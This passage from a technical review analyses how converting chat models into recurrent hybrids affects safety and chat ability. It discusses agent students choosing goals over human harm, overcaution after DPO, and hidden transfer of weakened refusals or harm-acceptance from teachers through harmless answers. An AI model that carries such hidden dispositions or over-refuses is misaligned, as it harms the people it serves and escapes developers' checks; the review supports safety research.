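It is unclear how safe the teachers were. Budathoki and colleagues introduce them as the standard instruction-tuned models but describe the teacher as fine-tuned in a table of utility scores. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the 9B Gemma model with the chat template, and its rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.05% to 46.36%. If the students learned from teachers altered in this way, part of the loss of safety may have come from the teachers rather than the harmless data.

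Training in the plain format did less harm than training with the chat template, but this advantage depended partly on the format used for testing. When Budathoki and colleagues also tested in the plain format, the Gemma student trained that way had a rate of 40.99% on SORRY-Bench, against 19.92% for the original. The Qwen student's rate was 57.65%, higher than that of the student trained with the chat template. Plain-format training seems to have weakened refusal in the plain format while leaving it mostly intact in the chat format, which the training did not use.

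This matters for conversions that use only web text, such as those by Goldstein and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. On this evidence, web text might be less likely than harmless chats to weaken refusals in the chat format. But a student with intact attention layers can keep its chat behavior because training doesn't change it, whereas a converted student has new layers that must first learn to handle the chat markers, and web text gives them little practice at that.

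### Whether the student's template is the main cause

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template causes most of the damage and the teacher's matters less. To test this, they gave the same examples to the teacher in one format and to the student in the other. The attack success rates below are in percent and include the matched conditions for comparison.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
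|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before distillation | – | 12.18 | 26.72 | 11.56 | 16.04 |
| plain | plain | 29.81 | 27.36 | 14.25 | 19.18 |
| plain | chat | 11.44 | 26.36 | 12.50 | 16.90 |
| chat | plain | 13.44 | 28.33 | 12.75 | 18.33 |
| chat | chat | 39.75 | 30.86 | 19.56 | 51.36 |

The evidence that the student's template matters comes from the two mixed conditions. There, students that saw the chat template did worse than students that saw the plain format, but by only 0.25 to 2 points.

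The student's template does not seem to be the main cause, because switching it from plain to chat does not consistently do harm. With a plain-format teacher, the switch lowered the attack success rate in three of the four comparisons, including from 29.81% to 13.44% for Llama on HarmBench. Llama's lowest rates on that test came from the two mixed conditions, in which teacher and student used different formats, and these were close to its starting rate. The pattern is less regular on SORRY-Bench, where one mixed condition was slightly worse for Llama than using the plain format for both.

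The results better fit an interaction between the teacher's and student's prompt formats. Large losses appear when both see the chat template, as Budathoki and colleagues note in discussing the matched condition. It is unclear why mixing the formats would help. The students may have learned less when the teacher's probabilities came from a differently formatted prompt, but the comparison does not report the students' utility, which would have shown whether they did.

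Llama's 29.81% in the plain format also looks unstable. The plain-format student stayed at 12.56% when trained with reverse KL instead of forward KL, and a half-and-half mixture of chat and plain examples gave 23.06%, below either format alone. Budathoki and colleagues averaged the SORRY-Bench scores over three random seeds but don't describe doing so for HarmBench. The harm from the chat template is better supported because it also appears with reverse KL, where Llama reached 26.63%. In all three families, chat-template training also moved the refusal direction much further than plain-format training did.

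Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model learns to associate the markers around the user's and the assistant's turns with deciding whether to refuse. Thousands of examples in which a helpful answer always follows those markers could weaken the association. Conversion on chat data would normally use the chat template for both teacher and student, so it is closest to the condition that did the most damage.

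### What harmless answers carry over from the teacher

In conversion, the teacher is usually the original model, which may make training on harmless data less damaging to safety behavior. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into copies of themselves, using the teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. On 100 harmful prompts, the attack success rate was 1% for the Llama teacher and 2% for its student, a difference of one prompt. For Qwen, the rates were 4% and 6%, a difference of two.

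Budathoki and colleagues found much larger losses, which suggests that it matters who wrote the answers. A model that trains on its own answers has little to change. The comparison is loose, though, because König and colleagues also used far fewer examples and trained for three passes instead of eight.

Their main experiment used teachers with weakened refusal. While the teacher wrote its harmless answers, König and colleagues pushed its activations against the refusal direction, with varying strength. They then trained a new student on each set of answers and calculated how much of the teacher's loss had reached it:

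τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − intact teacher's rate)

Although no student saw a harmful request in training, the Qwen student complied with 60% of the harmful prompts at the strongest setting, where its teacher complied with 92%. This gives a τ of (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Even when a mild weakening brought the Qwen teacher's rate to only 23%, its student's rate was 12%. The Llama student was more resistant, staying at 5% when its teacher's rate was 45% and rising to 25% when the teacher's rate reached 94%.

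Researchers call this subliminal learning, and earlier work found it most reliably when teacher and student start from the same model. A converted student shares most of its weights with its teacher, so it may be susceptible too, although König and colleagues did not change the architecture. The risk is that a developer might use a fine-tuned version of the chat model as the teacher, check that its answers look harmless, and miss that the fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

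The control students do not show that harmless answers from a safe teacher can restore refusals in a damaged student. They could already refuse and kept that ability, whereas a newly converted student may have lost it.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, come closer to testing transfer in both directions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people and another to avoid them, then had both answer ordinary science and reasoning questions, keeping only those that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. They then trained students from three other base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, on these answers and tested them on ManagerBench, where the model acts as an agent and must choose between its assigned goal and avoiding harm to people.

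Qwen2.5-7B chose to avoid harm in 58.7% of cases when distilled from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% when distilled from the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. A second teacher family, based on Mistral, gave weaker and less regular results.

Tang and Yen compared the two teachers' most likely next token at every position of an answer. The teachers diverged at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words, so inspecting the answers would not have revealed the difference. Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell only from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of other positions did not have this effect.

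The students of the harm-avoiding teacher were not reliably safer than the other students on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusals. The two teachers barely differed on those tests, so the result is not strong evidence that refusal cannot spread through harmless answers. It does show that a model's choices as an agent can change without a matching change in how often it refuses.

### Adding refusals to the data

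Training the student on good refusals to harmful prompts, the obvious remedy, can make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this result for models that kept their architecture, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial model, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students with 3,150 different prompts, including some in languages absent from the training data.

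| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. The teacher, o1-mini, had a rate of 3.1% on the same test, so the students became less safe even with a safer teacher. Repeated runs confirmed the increase for Gemma and Qwen, but the increase for Llama was not statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar rate, 19.8%.

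Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the kind of answers o1-mini gave. Their language-model judge classed 57.2% of the answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without providing anything harmful. To write a boundary answer, a model must gauge how far it can safely go. A small student may learn to engage with the request without learning to gauge that limit.

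The last column of the table supports this explanation. With simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half. The smaller training set may explain part of the improvement. Gemma still lost some safety, so boundary answers cannot be the only cause.

Training on simple refusals lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 70.4% to 61.5%, about as much as training on the full data did. A student trained only on refusals might also refuse harmless requests, which these attack success rates don't measure.

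The result is a reason to train the converted model on the original model's own refusals. The student already shares the MLP layers that helped produce them, so it should learn them more easily than answers from an unrelated, more capable model. This is only a plausible inference, because the experiments used unconverted models. A developer would still need to mix the refusals with ordinary answers and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

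### Safety training after distillation

Developers can also apply safety training to the student after distillation. Tang and Yen compared three ways to do this. Safety fine-tuning and generic DPO both used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, while targeted DPO used preference pairs modeled on the ManagerBench scenarios. The table shows the results, in percent, for students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B teacher. Lower is safer for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and higher is better in the other two columns.

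| Student and further training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Avoids harm as an agent | Accuracy on unseen science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21.0 | 48.9 | 45.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety fine-tuning | 60.0 | 76.6 | 3.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generic DPO | 7.0 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted DPO | 21.5 | 48.6 | 54.0 | 56.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, none | 9.0 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 62.3 |
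| Granite-4.1-8B, safety fine-tuning | 64.5 | 80.2 | 7.6 | 36.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, generic DPO | 0.5 | 10.2 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, targeted DPO | 9.5 | 25.9 | 62.6 | 62.7 |

Safety fine-tuning made the students far more dangerous. Generic DPO used matching prompts with good results, so the prompts cannot explain this. Accuracy on science questions also fell by 13 and 26 points, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged the students in general. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with simple refusals, so safety fine-tuning does not always fail, but the name of a dataset or training stage does not guarantee its effect.

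Generic DPO worked well on refusals and left accuracy about the same. It also made Granite more cautious when caution didn't benefit people. In scenarios that put only property at risk, Granite pursued its assigned goal 68.7% of the time, down from 86.2%. This resembles over-refusal, but in an agent's decisions rather than its answers to users.

Targeted DPO raised harm avoidance but left scores on the two refusal tests almost unchanged. Preference training evidently improves the behavior its pairs cover and may do nothing for a related one, so the DPO stage in Wang and colleagues' recipe should not count as safety training unless the preference pairs include refusals. That stage uses the teacher as the reference model, but this does not solve the problem because it compares the student with the teacher only on the prompts in the data.

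Generic DPO also did not erase the influence of an unsafe teacher. After DPO, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student in the table. On HarmBench, it looked slightly safer than the other student (4.0% against 7.0%), so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the remaining difference.

### On-policy distillation with harmful prompts

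On-policy distillation trains the student on replies it writes itself, so it can correct mistakes that never appear in the teacher's answers. Suppose a student tends to open its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". If the teacher always refuses such requests, its answers never contain this opening, and a student trained on them gets no training on what should come next. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the opening itself, and the teacher's probabilities for the next token can train it to switch to a refusal, provided the teacher would do the same at that point.

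In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested distillation from SafeLM-1.7B, a model trained on safety material throughout pretraining. This material included rewritten versions of harmful web pages and refusal dialogues, and was meant to make the model's safety harder to remove. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a transformer of the same design with ordinary pretraining. The student generated continuations of prompts from the safety material, and the teacher scored them with reverse KL. At the same time, the student trained on ordinary chat data and public safety data.

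Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K to see whether refusals would survive further training on harmless data. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four tests.

| Training | Before math fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, teacher with ordinary pretraining and safety post-training | 1.78% | 15.82% |
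| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |

All the methods look adequate before the math fine-tuning. They all included the same public safety data, so on-policy distillation was not necessary for low initial rates. Its advantage appeared only after further training. Developers often continue to train a converted student after distillation, for example on longer texts, so a safety test before that step could be misleading.

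The last two rows differ in both the training text and the loss. Training on SafeLM's answers used forward KL, while the on-policy version used reverse KL, so some of the benefit may come from the loss rather than from the student's own text.

The third row is the most relevant to conversion because its teacher, like most chat models, had ordinary pretraining and acquired its safety in post-training. On-policy distillation from this teacher left the student no more robust than safety post-training alone. One possible reason is that post-training often teaches a model to refuse in its first few tokens but does less to change what it writes once it has begun to comply. Such a teacher would give the student poor training signal after the student has begun to comply, which is where on-policy distillation should help most.

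Larger students also benefited from a SafeLM teacher, but less. For Llama-3-8B, the rate after math fine-tuning was 11.86%, compared with 16.66% for safety post-training alone. These students split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, which made the teacher's probabilities harder to use. A converted student normally keeps its teacher's tokenizer, so it would not have this problem. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the math data with harmful examples, the distilled SmolLM2 lost its advantage. Their tests of general ability cover knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the safer students refused more harmless requests.

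On-policy distillation doesn't prevent a student from picking up its teacher's acceptance of harm either. Tang and Yen repeated their experiment with students that wrote all the answers themselves and teachers that only scored those answers. The Granite student avoided harm in 33.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one.

For a converted model to learn to refuse through on-policy distillation, the teacher must refuse reliably, even partway through an answer, and the prompts must include harmful ones. Without harmful prompts, the student would not write the answers that need correcting. Raje and colleagues used on-policy distillation to repair a converted model's general fluency, which does not by itself meet either requirement.

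## Chat and instruction-following scores of converted models

Developers publish far more about how well converted models chat than about whether they refuse harmful requests. The chat scores need careful interpretation because many of the best ones come from students that received new preference training after distillation. These students may have kept their teacher's behavior, relearned it from the new data, or done some of both.

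### What the main tests measure

MT-Bench has 80 questions in areas such as writing, math and coding. After the model answers, it receives a second question that builds on the first, for example a request to shorten its answer to two sentences. A judge model, originally GPT-4, rates each answer from 1 to 10. The final score is the average of these ratings, which is about 1 for a model that writes nonsense.

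AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn requests. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the model's answer with one written by a version of GPT-4, and the score is the win rate, the percentage of comparisons the model wins. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the test also has a length-controlled version. This version uses a logistic regression to predict the winner from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, then recomputes the win rate with the length term set to zero. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

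IFEval measures instruction-following more literally. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or avoiding commas. The score is the share of instructions or prompts that the model satisfies. Scoring doesn't require a judge, but an answer can follow every instruction and still be wrong or unhelpful.

None of these tests measures refusal of harmful requests.

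### Scores at each attention share

Wang and colleagues tested their students on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The table below gives the scores by attention share. The Llama-3 and Zephyr students all went through DPO after distillation, but the Llama-3.1 students did not.

| Model | Attention share | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (teacher) | 100% | 8.00 | 22.90 | 22.60 |
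| Mamba student | 50% | 7.35 | 29.61 | 26.69 |
| Mamba student | 25% | 6.86 | 25.85 | 22.50 |
| Mamba student | 12.5% | 6.46 | 20.76 | 17.93 |
| Mamba-2 student | 50% | 7.32 | 26.78 | 22.69 |
| Mamba-2 student | 25% | 6.74 | 22.75 | 19.01 |
| Mamba-2 student | 12.5% | 6.48 | 20.25 | 16.88 |
| Mamba-2 student | 0% | 5.64 | 14.49 | 10.88 |
| Zephyr-7B (teacher) | 100% | 7.34 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Mamba student | 50% | 7.31 | 20.66 | 16.69 |
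| Mamba student | 25% | 7.03 | 17.16 | 13.11 |
| Mamba student | 12.5% | 6.40 | 15.32 | 12.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (original) | 100% | 8.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Mamba student, no DPO | 50% | 7.7 | 18.97 | 21.22 |
| Mamba-2 student, no DPO | 50% | 7.6 | 18.99 | 21.55 |

On MT-Bench, every student scores below its teacher, and the loss grows as the share of attention layers falls. The Llama-3 students with Mamba layers lose 0.65 points when they keep 50% of the attention layers, 1.14 at 25% and 1.54 at 12.5%, and the Mamba-2 student without attention loses 2.36. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe a hybrid with a quarter of the attention layers as comparable to the original on chat tests. This is fair for the Zephyr student, which loses 0.31 points, but generous for Llama-3.

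Access to preference data may explain part of this difference. Zephyr and its students trained on the same public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, so the students could repeat much of the original preference training. The Llama-3 students could not do this because Meta's preference data for Llama-3 is not public. The Llama-3 teacher also started with a higher score, which left more room for a drop.

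On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, the Llama-3 student with half its attention layers beats its teacher by 6.7 points, and the Zephyr students beat theirs at every attention share tested. The Llama-3 Mamba student with 25% of its attention layers leads its teacher by 3 points on the length-controlled win rate but is level with it on the raw win rate. If the margins printed beside the scores are standard errors, as is usual for AlpacaEval, the 3-point lead could be due to chance, but the 6.7-point lead is very unlikely to be.

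### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student probably beats its teacher by this much because of the extra preference training, since conversion that only preserved behavior would not be expected to produce such a large gain. The form of the DPO loss shows why this explanation is likely.

For one prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, let m = log p(y_w|x) − log p(y_l|x). This measures how strongly a model favors the preferred answer. Since Wang and colleagues use the teacher as the reference model, the DPO loss becomes

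loss = −log σ( β (m_student − m_teacher) )

A student that preserved its teacher's preferences exactly would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on every pair. Training can lower this loss only by making the student favor the preferred answers more strongly than the teacher does. With β at 0.1, for example, the loss falls to 0.31 when m_student exceeds m_teacher by 10. This stage therefore moves the student beyond its teacher toward the preferences in the data, although the reference model limits how far.

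UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. A student that learns to write answers GPT-4 rates highly should do well on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. It should gain less on MT-Bench, which has a similar judge, because half the answers come in a second turn and several areas call for math, code or reasoning, where better style helps less.

A comparison with Falcon-Mamba's instruct version, which Wang and colleagues list as having only supervised fine-tuning, supports this explanation. That model scores 6.40 on MT-Bench and 4.04% on AlpacaEval 2. The Mamba-2 student without attention scores lower on MT-Bench (5.64) but higher on AlpacaEval 2 (14.49%). The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

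The Llama-3.1 students, which had no DPO, did not beat the original model on either test. On AlpacaEval 2, they scored about 2 points below the original with length control and almost the same without it. However, their larger teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, may have raised their scores.

Wang and colleagues also applied DPO to the Llama-3.1 students, and reported multiple-choice but not chat results for these versions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, DPO raised the Mamba student from 40.02 to 46.07 and the Mamba-2 student from 40.31 to 50.22, putting both above the original model's 42.67. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both students scored well below the original with or without DPO.

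### Preserved and relearned behavior

The most direct evidence about what was preserved is an ablation in which Wang and colleagues left out parts of the recipe to see what each contributed. The student models were distilled from Zephyr, which scores 7.34 on MT-Bench.

| Training | MT-Bench, 50% attention | MT-Bench, 25% attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 5.55 | 5.01 |
| Distillation and supervised fine-tuning | 5.61 | 4.97 |
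| Distillation and DPO | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| All three | 6.69 | 6.10 |

The first row comes closest here to measuring preservation. When scores are counted from the minimum of 1, the student that kept half its attention layers has 72% of its teacher's points (4.55 of 6.34), and the student that kept a quarter has 63%. These percentages probably overstate what the copied weights preserved by themselves, because distillation trained the students on their teacher's chat answers.

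Supervised fine-tuning and DPO together add 1.14 points at the higher attention share and 1.09 at the lower. The finished 50% student in the main results scores 7.31, which is 0.62 higher than its counterpart in the ablation. Much of that gap is probably due to fine-tuning data, since the ablation used only OpenHermes 2.5 and the main recipe added two more datasets. The finished student nearly matches the teacher's 7.34, but about 1.8 points of its score seem to come from training after distillation, so the match doesn't show that chat behavior survived conversion almost intact.

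Wang and colleagues don't explain why the two later stages help only in combination, and the scores don't show why either. Each stage alone did roughly nothing, since changes of 0.06 or 0.13 points are too small to interpret on a test with 80 questions. DPO changes the relative probabilities of a student's answers, and this may help only after fine-tuning has made good answers more likely.

How the ablation student compares with Zephyr also depends on the benchmark. With all three stages, it scored 0.65 points below Zephyr on MT-Bench, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.11%, slightly above Zephyr's 13.20%.

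These scores depend on the starting weights as well as on later training. When Wang and colleagues repeated the recipe with random weights in the new recurrent layers, the student scored 1.04 on MT-Bench and won 0.02% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, even though it had kept half the attention layers and received the same fine-tuning and preference data. Those data are evidently effective only when the network already works.

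This doesn't show that the copied weights carried chat behavior itself, because the student with random layers lost nearly everything, scoring 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The copied weights may have given the successful students mainly general language ability, from which the students could relearn how to chat, or they may have preserved much of the chat behavior as well. Comparing two students converted with identical training, one from a chat model and one from its base model, would test this.

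If a student had kept its chat behavior through distillation alone, there would be some reason to expect other post-trained behavior, such as refusal, to survive too. But the score of a student that learned to chat again from new data mostly reflects what those data cover. The ablation used only MT-Bench, so it did not directly measure how any stage affected refusals.

### First and second turns

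For the Llama-3 students, Wang and colleagues also give separate MT-Bench scores for the first and second turns.

| Student | Attention share | First turn | Second turn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 50% | 7.82 | 6.88 | 0.94 |
| Mamba | 25% | 7.56 | 6.15 | 1.41 |
| Mamba | 12.5% | 6.91 | 6.01 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | 50% | 7.93 | 6.70 | 1.23 |
| Mamba-2 | 25% | 7.24 | 6.24 | 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 12.5% | 6.83 | 6.13 | 0.70 |
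| Mamba-2 | 0% | 6.16 | 5.11 | 1.05 |

Every student does worse in the second turn. These scores are weak evidence that fixed-size memory is the cause, although there are reasons to expect it to have this effect. If recurrent layers were the main cause, the drop would probably grow as the attention share falls, but it is largest at 25% and smallest at 12.5%.

The paper gives the teacher's average score of 8.00 but not its score for each turn. If Llama-3 scored 8.00 in both turns, the Mamba student with half the attention layers would have lost 0.18 points in the first turn and 1.12 in the second, and conversion would have mainly damaged the ability to continue a conversation. But second questions may be harder for every model. If the teacher's score dropped by 0.94 in the second turn, as the student's did, the student would have lost 0.65 points in each turn, and conversion would have affected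 both turns equally. The published averages fit both possibilities.

### Skills that chat scores can hide

A student can also chat almost as well as its teacher but lose abilities that users would expect of a good chat model. Wang and colleagues tested the Llama-3 students on GSM8K math problems without worked examples. The Mamba students solved 67.85% of the problems at an attention share of 50%, 40.64% at 25% and 26.91% at 12.5%. The Mamba-2 students solved 59.36%, 38.13% and 35.03% at the same shares.

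The Mamba student with the lowest attention share scores 12% lower on MT-Bench and 60% lower on GSM8K than the student with the highest. The student with 12.5% attention is within about 2 points of its teacher on AlpacaEval 2, so that score gives little indication that it solves far fewer math problems than the 50% hybrid. Most requests in a chat test don't depend on a chain of exact steps, and when one does, a judge may not notice an error. The GSM8K results don't include the teacher, so they measure the effect of removing more attention layers but not the full loss from conversion.

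Refusal might be a matter of style that new training restores easily, or it might depend on prompt details that a student model with little attention handles badly. Average chat scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, which matters for safety testing.

### Newer scores from xLSTM conversions

The most useful recent chat results come from *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger et al., 2026), which converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to xLSTM, another recurrent design. The conversion replaces every full attention layer with one that combines a recurrent part with attention to the latest 512 tokens and the first four. A learned gate sets the balance between the two. The converted model's memory stays fixed in size, but in a short conversation it can still use ordinary attention for much of the text.

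Instead of one student, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained four from the same starting weights. These experts specialized in math, science, code, and chat with instruction-following, and each trained on about 5 billion tokens. The final model's weights are a weighted average of the four experts' weights:

θ_merged = λ_1 θ_1 + λ_2 θ_2 + λ_3 θ_3 + λ_4 θ_4, where the λ's are non-negative and add up to one

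With GPT-5.1 as the judge, both merged students scored higher than their teachers on MT-Bench. On IFEval, the Llama chat expert scored below its teacher, and merging it with the other experts closed a large part of the gap. For Qwen, merging changed instruction-following relatively little.

As with the 2024 students, a judge can prefer the student's answers even where a stricter test shows a loss. New data probably help explain the preference this time. Preference training cannot, because the recipe has no DPO stage. Hauzenberger and colleagues gave the next token in the training text a weight of 0.9 in the loss and the KL divergence from the teacher a weight of only 0.1. The text came from collections that NVIDIA and the developers of Olmo assembled for newer models. A student trained this way is likely to differ from a teacher released in 2024, and the judge may well favor its answers where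 they differ.

In the first stage of Wang and colleagues' recipe, both parts of the loss trained the student to match its teacher. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' recipe, most of the loss trains the student to match text from other sources. When they trained only on the KL divergence in a separate experiment with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were worse. They concluded that pure imitation constrained the student too much. A developer who wants the best scores may therefore choose a recipe that preserves less of the teacher.

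Adding math, science and code experts improves instruction-following, which is a little surprising. Averaging may undo some of the damage from training. Suppose each expert moves the same distance from the shared starting weights, and the four directions are unrelated. Their equal average is then only half as far from the start, because the four movements partly cancel out. If the starting weights still held some of the teacher's instruction-following, the average could recover behavior that each expert had partly lost. The improvement would then come from preserving the teacher's behavior, unlike the gain on MT-Bench.

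The Qwen result fits this account. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the Qwen experts at a learning rate about 14 times lower than the Llama experts, so the Qwen experts had probably changed less and averaging had less damage to undo. Other explanations are possible, including that the math and code data contain instructions of their own. Hauzenberger and colleagues also chose the merging weights using small evaluations, which could have favored mixtures that do well on particular tests.

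The summary measure is the smallest tolerance at which the student matches its teacher on at least half of the tests. It was 0.02 for the Llama student and 0.05 for the Qwen student. These are good results, but the measure doesn't reflect how badly the student does on the other half, so it should not replace the separate chat scores. A developer who cares about instruction-following would still need to look at IFEval by itself.

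### Conversions without comparable chat scores

Most papers on other recent conversions report different tests. In *Zebra-Llama*, Yang, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2025) converted Llama chat models into models with Mamba-2 in some layers and a compressed form of attention in the rest, and finished with DPO, using the student itself as the reference model. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes converting the small base model Qwen3-0.6B-Base at an attention share of 25%. The table lists each group's main tests.

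| Conversion | Teacher | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llamba (2025) | post-trained | multiple choice, last word of a passage |
| RADLADS (2025) | mostly post-trained | multiple choice, last word of a passage, math, code, long-text retrieval |
| Zebra-Llama (2025) | post-trained | multiple choice, math, long-text retrieval |
| HypeNet (2026) | post-trained | common-sense reasoning, long-text recall |
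| Attention to Mamba (2026) | base | perplexity, general language tasks |
| Stuck on "A" (2026) | base | multiple choice |
| OPAL (2026) | post-trained | multiple choice, long-text retrieval, math |
| xLSTM (2026) | both | multiple choice, math, code, science, MT-Bench, IFEval |

Chen and colleagues call their student models HypeNet, and Raje and colleagues call their method OPAL. Moudgil and colleagues' student models come close to their teacher, with a perplexity of 14.01 against the teacher's 13.86. But the teacher was a base model, so this result is not evidence that post-training survives conversion.

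For the post-trained models, the main problem is that multiple-choice tests usually don't require the model to write a reply. The testing software gives the model a question, computes the probability of each possible answer, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. A student that ignored a requested format, continued the user's message instead of answering it, or never stopped writing could therefore get the same score as one that did none of these things.

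Multiple-choice scores can also make a student look worse than it is. *Stuck on "A"* uses a diagnostic test of 161 questions, each given four times with the options rotated. The correct letter changes each time, so a student that always picks "A" is right exactly once in four. That student may still know the answers and have lost only the ability to express them as letters. The student's makers later gave it a persona through fine-tuning and DPO, but the original model was a base model, so the persona is newly learned behavior.

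Goldstein and colleagues report RADLADS results as relative scores, which divide the student's score by the teacher's after subtracting the score for random guessing from both. On this scale, QRWKV6-7B-Instruct recovers between 97% and 104% of its teacher's performance on five multiple-choice tests and 87% on MMLU. Raje and colleagues later tested the same student and several others on problems that require a written solution. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent.

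| Student | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B (RADLADS) | 91.9 | 27.4 |
| Llamba-3B | 71.1 | 50.7 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 86.1 | 61.3 |
| HypeNet-5B | 92.3 | 14.9 |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | 92.3 | 83.2 |
| OPAL-MiMo | 80.2 | 84.8 |

Yang and colleagues measured 62.77% for Zebra-Llama-3B and 47.76% for Llamba-3B, close to the 62.7% and 50.7% that Raje and colleagues found. This agreement somewhat reduces the concern that Raje and colleagues' settings favored their own method, OPAL, over its rivals. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that distillation into recurrent models has limits on complex tasks with long sequences.

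Multiple-choice scores can be misleading. Llamba-3B averaged 59.45 on eight multiple-choice tests, above the 58.13 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but its accuracy on GSM8K was about 20 percentage points lower.

To solve a GSM8K problem, a student must at least understand the request, write a relevant solution and give a final answer, though GSM8K is not an instruction-following test either. HypeNet-2B scored lowest in Raje and colleagues' comparison, solving 1.1% of the problems, compared with 83.5% for its teacher. This drop could come from lost arithmetic ability, failure to respond as a chat model should, or both. It fits Chen and colleagues' warning that conversion may weaken instruction-following, but only a test such as IFEval would measure that weakness.

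Goldstein and colleagues report a more specific loss of post-trained behavior in Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When they converted it using only web text, the converted model got stuck in repetitive loops while reasoning. Replacing 10% of the web text with worked reasoning from the OpenThoughts dataset removed the loops and produced what they call a reasonable chain of thought, but writing at greater length still helped the converted model less than it helped the original.

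OPAL-MiMo beat its teacher on GSM8K without new preference training or a stronger teacher. Outscoring the teacher is therefore not always a sign of new post-training. The student trained on math problems during on-policy distillation, which may have helped on this test. Its average over eight math scores was still lower than the teacher's, at 72.2 against 77.3.

A stronger teacher can raise a converted model's scores substantially. Yang and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter student with teachers of different sizes and averaged its scores on eight multiple-choice tests. The average was 49.11 with the original 1B model as teacher and 52.03 with an 8B teacher. The original model scored 51.87, so of these two students, only the one with the larger teacher matched it. To measure how much chat behavior survives, a developer would have to use the original model as the teacher, leave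 out new preference training, and test the original and converted models on MT-Bench and IFEval, with separate scores for each turn.

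## Instructions held in a fixed-size memory

A converted model could do well on short chat tests and still lose its instructions in a long conversation. An MT-Bench conversation ends after two turns, and an IFEval prompt gives its instructions just before the answer. A deployed chat model often has to follow instructions from much earlier, usually a developer's system prompt that applies to the whole conversation, and sometimes rules the user added along the way. A transformer can attend to these instructions at every token, but a recurrent layer can use them only if its state still contains them.

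### How an old instruction fades

The recurrent update is h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t. Replacing h_(t-1) with its own update gives

h_t = A_t A_(t-1) h_(t-2) + A_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + B_t x_t

Repeating this step back to the first token turns the state into a sum with one term per token. Since y_t = C_t h_t, an earlier token at position s contributes the following to the output at position t:

C_t (A_t A_(t-1) … A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

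The product in brackets has one factor for every token after s. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) uses the same expansion to explain why Mamba loses precise details over very long texts.

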